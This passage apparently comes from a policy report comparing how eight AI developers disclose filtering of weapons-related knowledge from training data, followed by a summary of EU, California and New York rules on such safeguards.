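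Four of them mention safety in connection with training data, but only in very general terms. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro lists safety filtering alongside the removal of duplicates and low-quality text. Its card for Gemma 3, a family of open models, is more specific about child sexual abuse material and personal information than about weapons. Google tested Gemma 3's knowledge of CBRN subjects and judged it low. But the models' fairly small size could explain that result, and it can't be attributed to filtering without a comparison to an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

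When Meta released Llama 4, it wrote that it used data filtering and other data measures to protect its models, but it did not specify what subjects it filtered. For Llama 3, it had listed unsafe websites, adult content, and sites with a lot of personal information. Amazon's safety framework includes a review of training data to find and remove material that could lead to unsafe behaviour. xAI described its filtering for Grok 4 as deduplication and classification, in much the same words Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4. It also reported scores on the WMDP benchmark. To prevent misuse in biology and chemistry, xAI relied on refusals and on filters that screen users' requests.

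The other four describe their data mostly in terms of quality, if they describe it at all. Microsoft carefully built the training data for its small Phi-4 model, using a lot of synthetic text, but it did so to improve reasoning and dealt with safety after pretraining. Alibaba labelled more than 30 trillion tokens for Qwen3 by educational value, subject and safety, among other things. Such labels would make it fairly easy to filter out hazardous knowledge, but Alibaba didn't report doing so. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 covers the balance of mathematics, code and languages in the corpus and contains nothing about weapons. Mistral's papers on its early open models hardly discuss the training data.

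None of the eight developers published a comparison between a model trained on filtered data and one trained without the filter. All of them have since released newer models, and the documentation for those may disclose more.

### What the law asks for

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary document that companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, lists filtering training data as an example of a suitable safeguard but doesn't require it. Other examples include training a model to refuse and screening its inputs and outputs.

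A more general requirement in the code could matter more for open-weight developers. Companies that sign the code agree to use safeguards robust enough to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. Under this requirement, it would be hard to defend using only refusal training in an open model. Filtering would be easier to defend, but a company would need evidence of how well it withstands fine-tuning, and Moonshot has not published any.

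California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model helps someone make CBRN weapons. Both laws leave the choice of safeguards to the company, so a developer could comply by describing its classifiers without saying whether it had removed anything from the training data.
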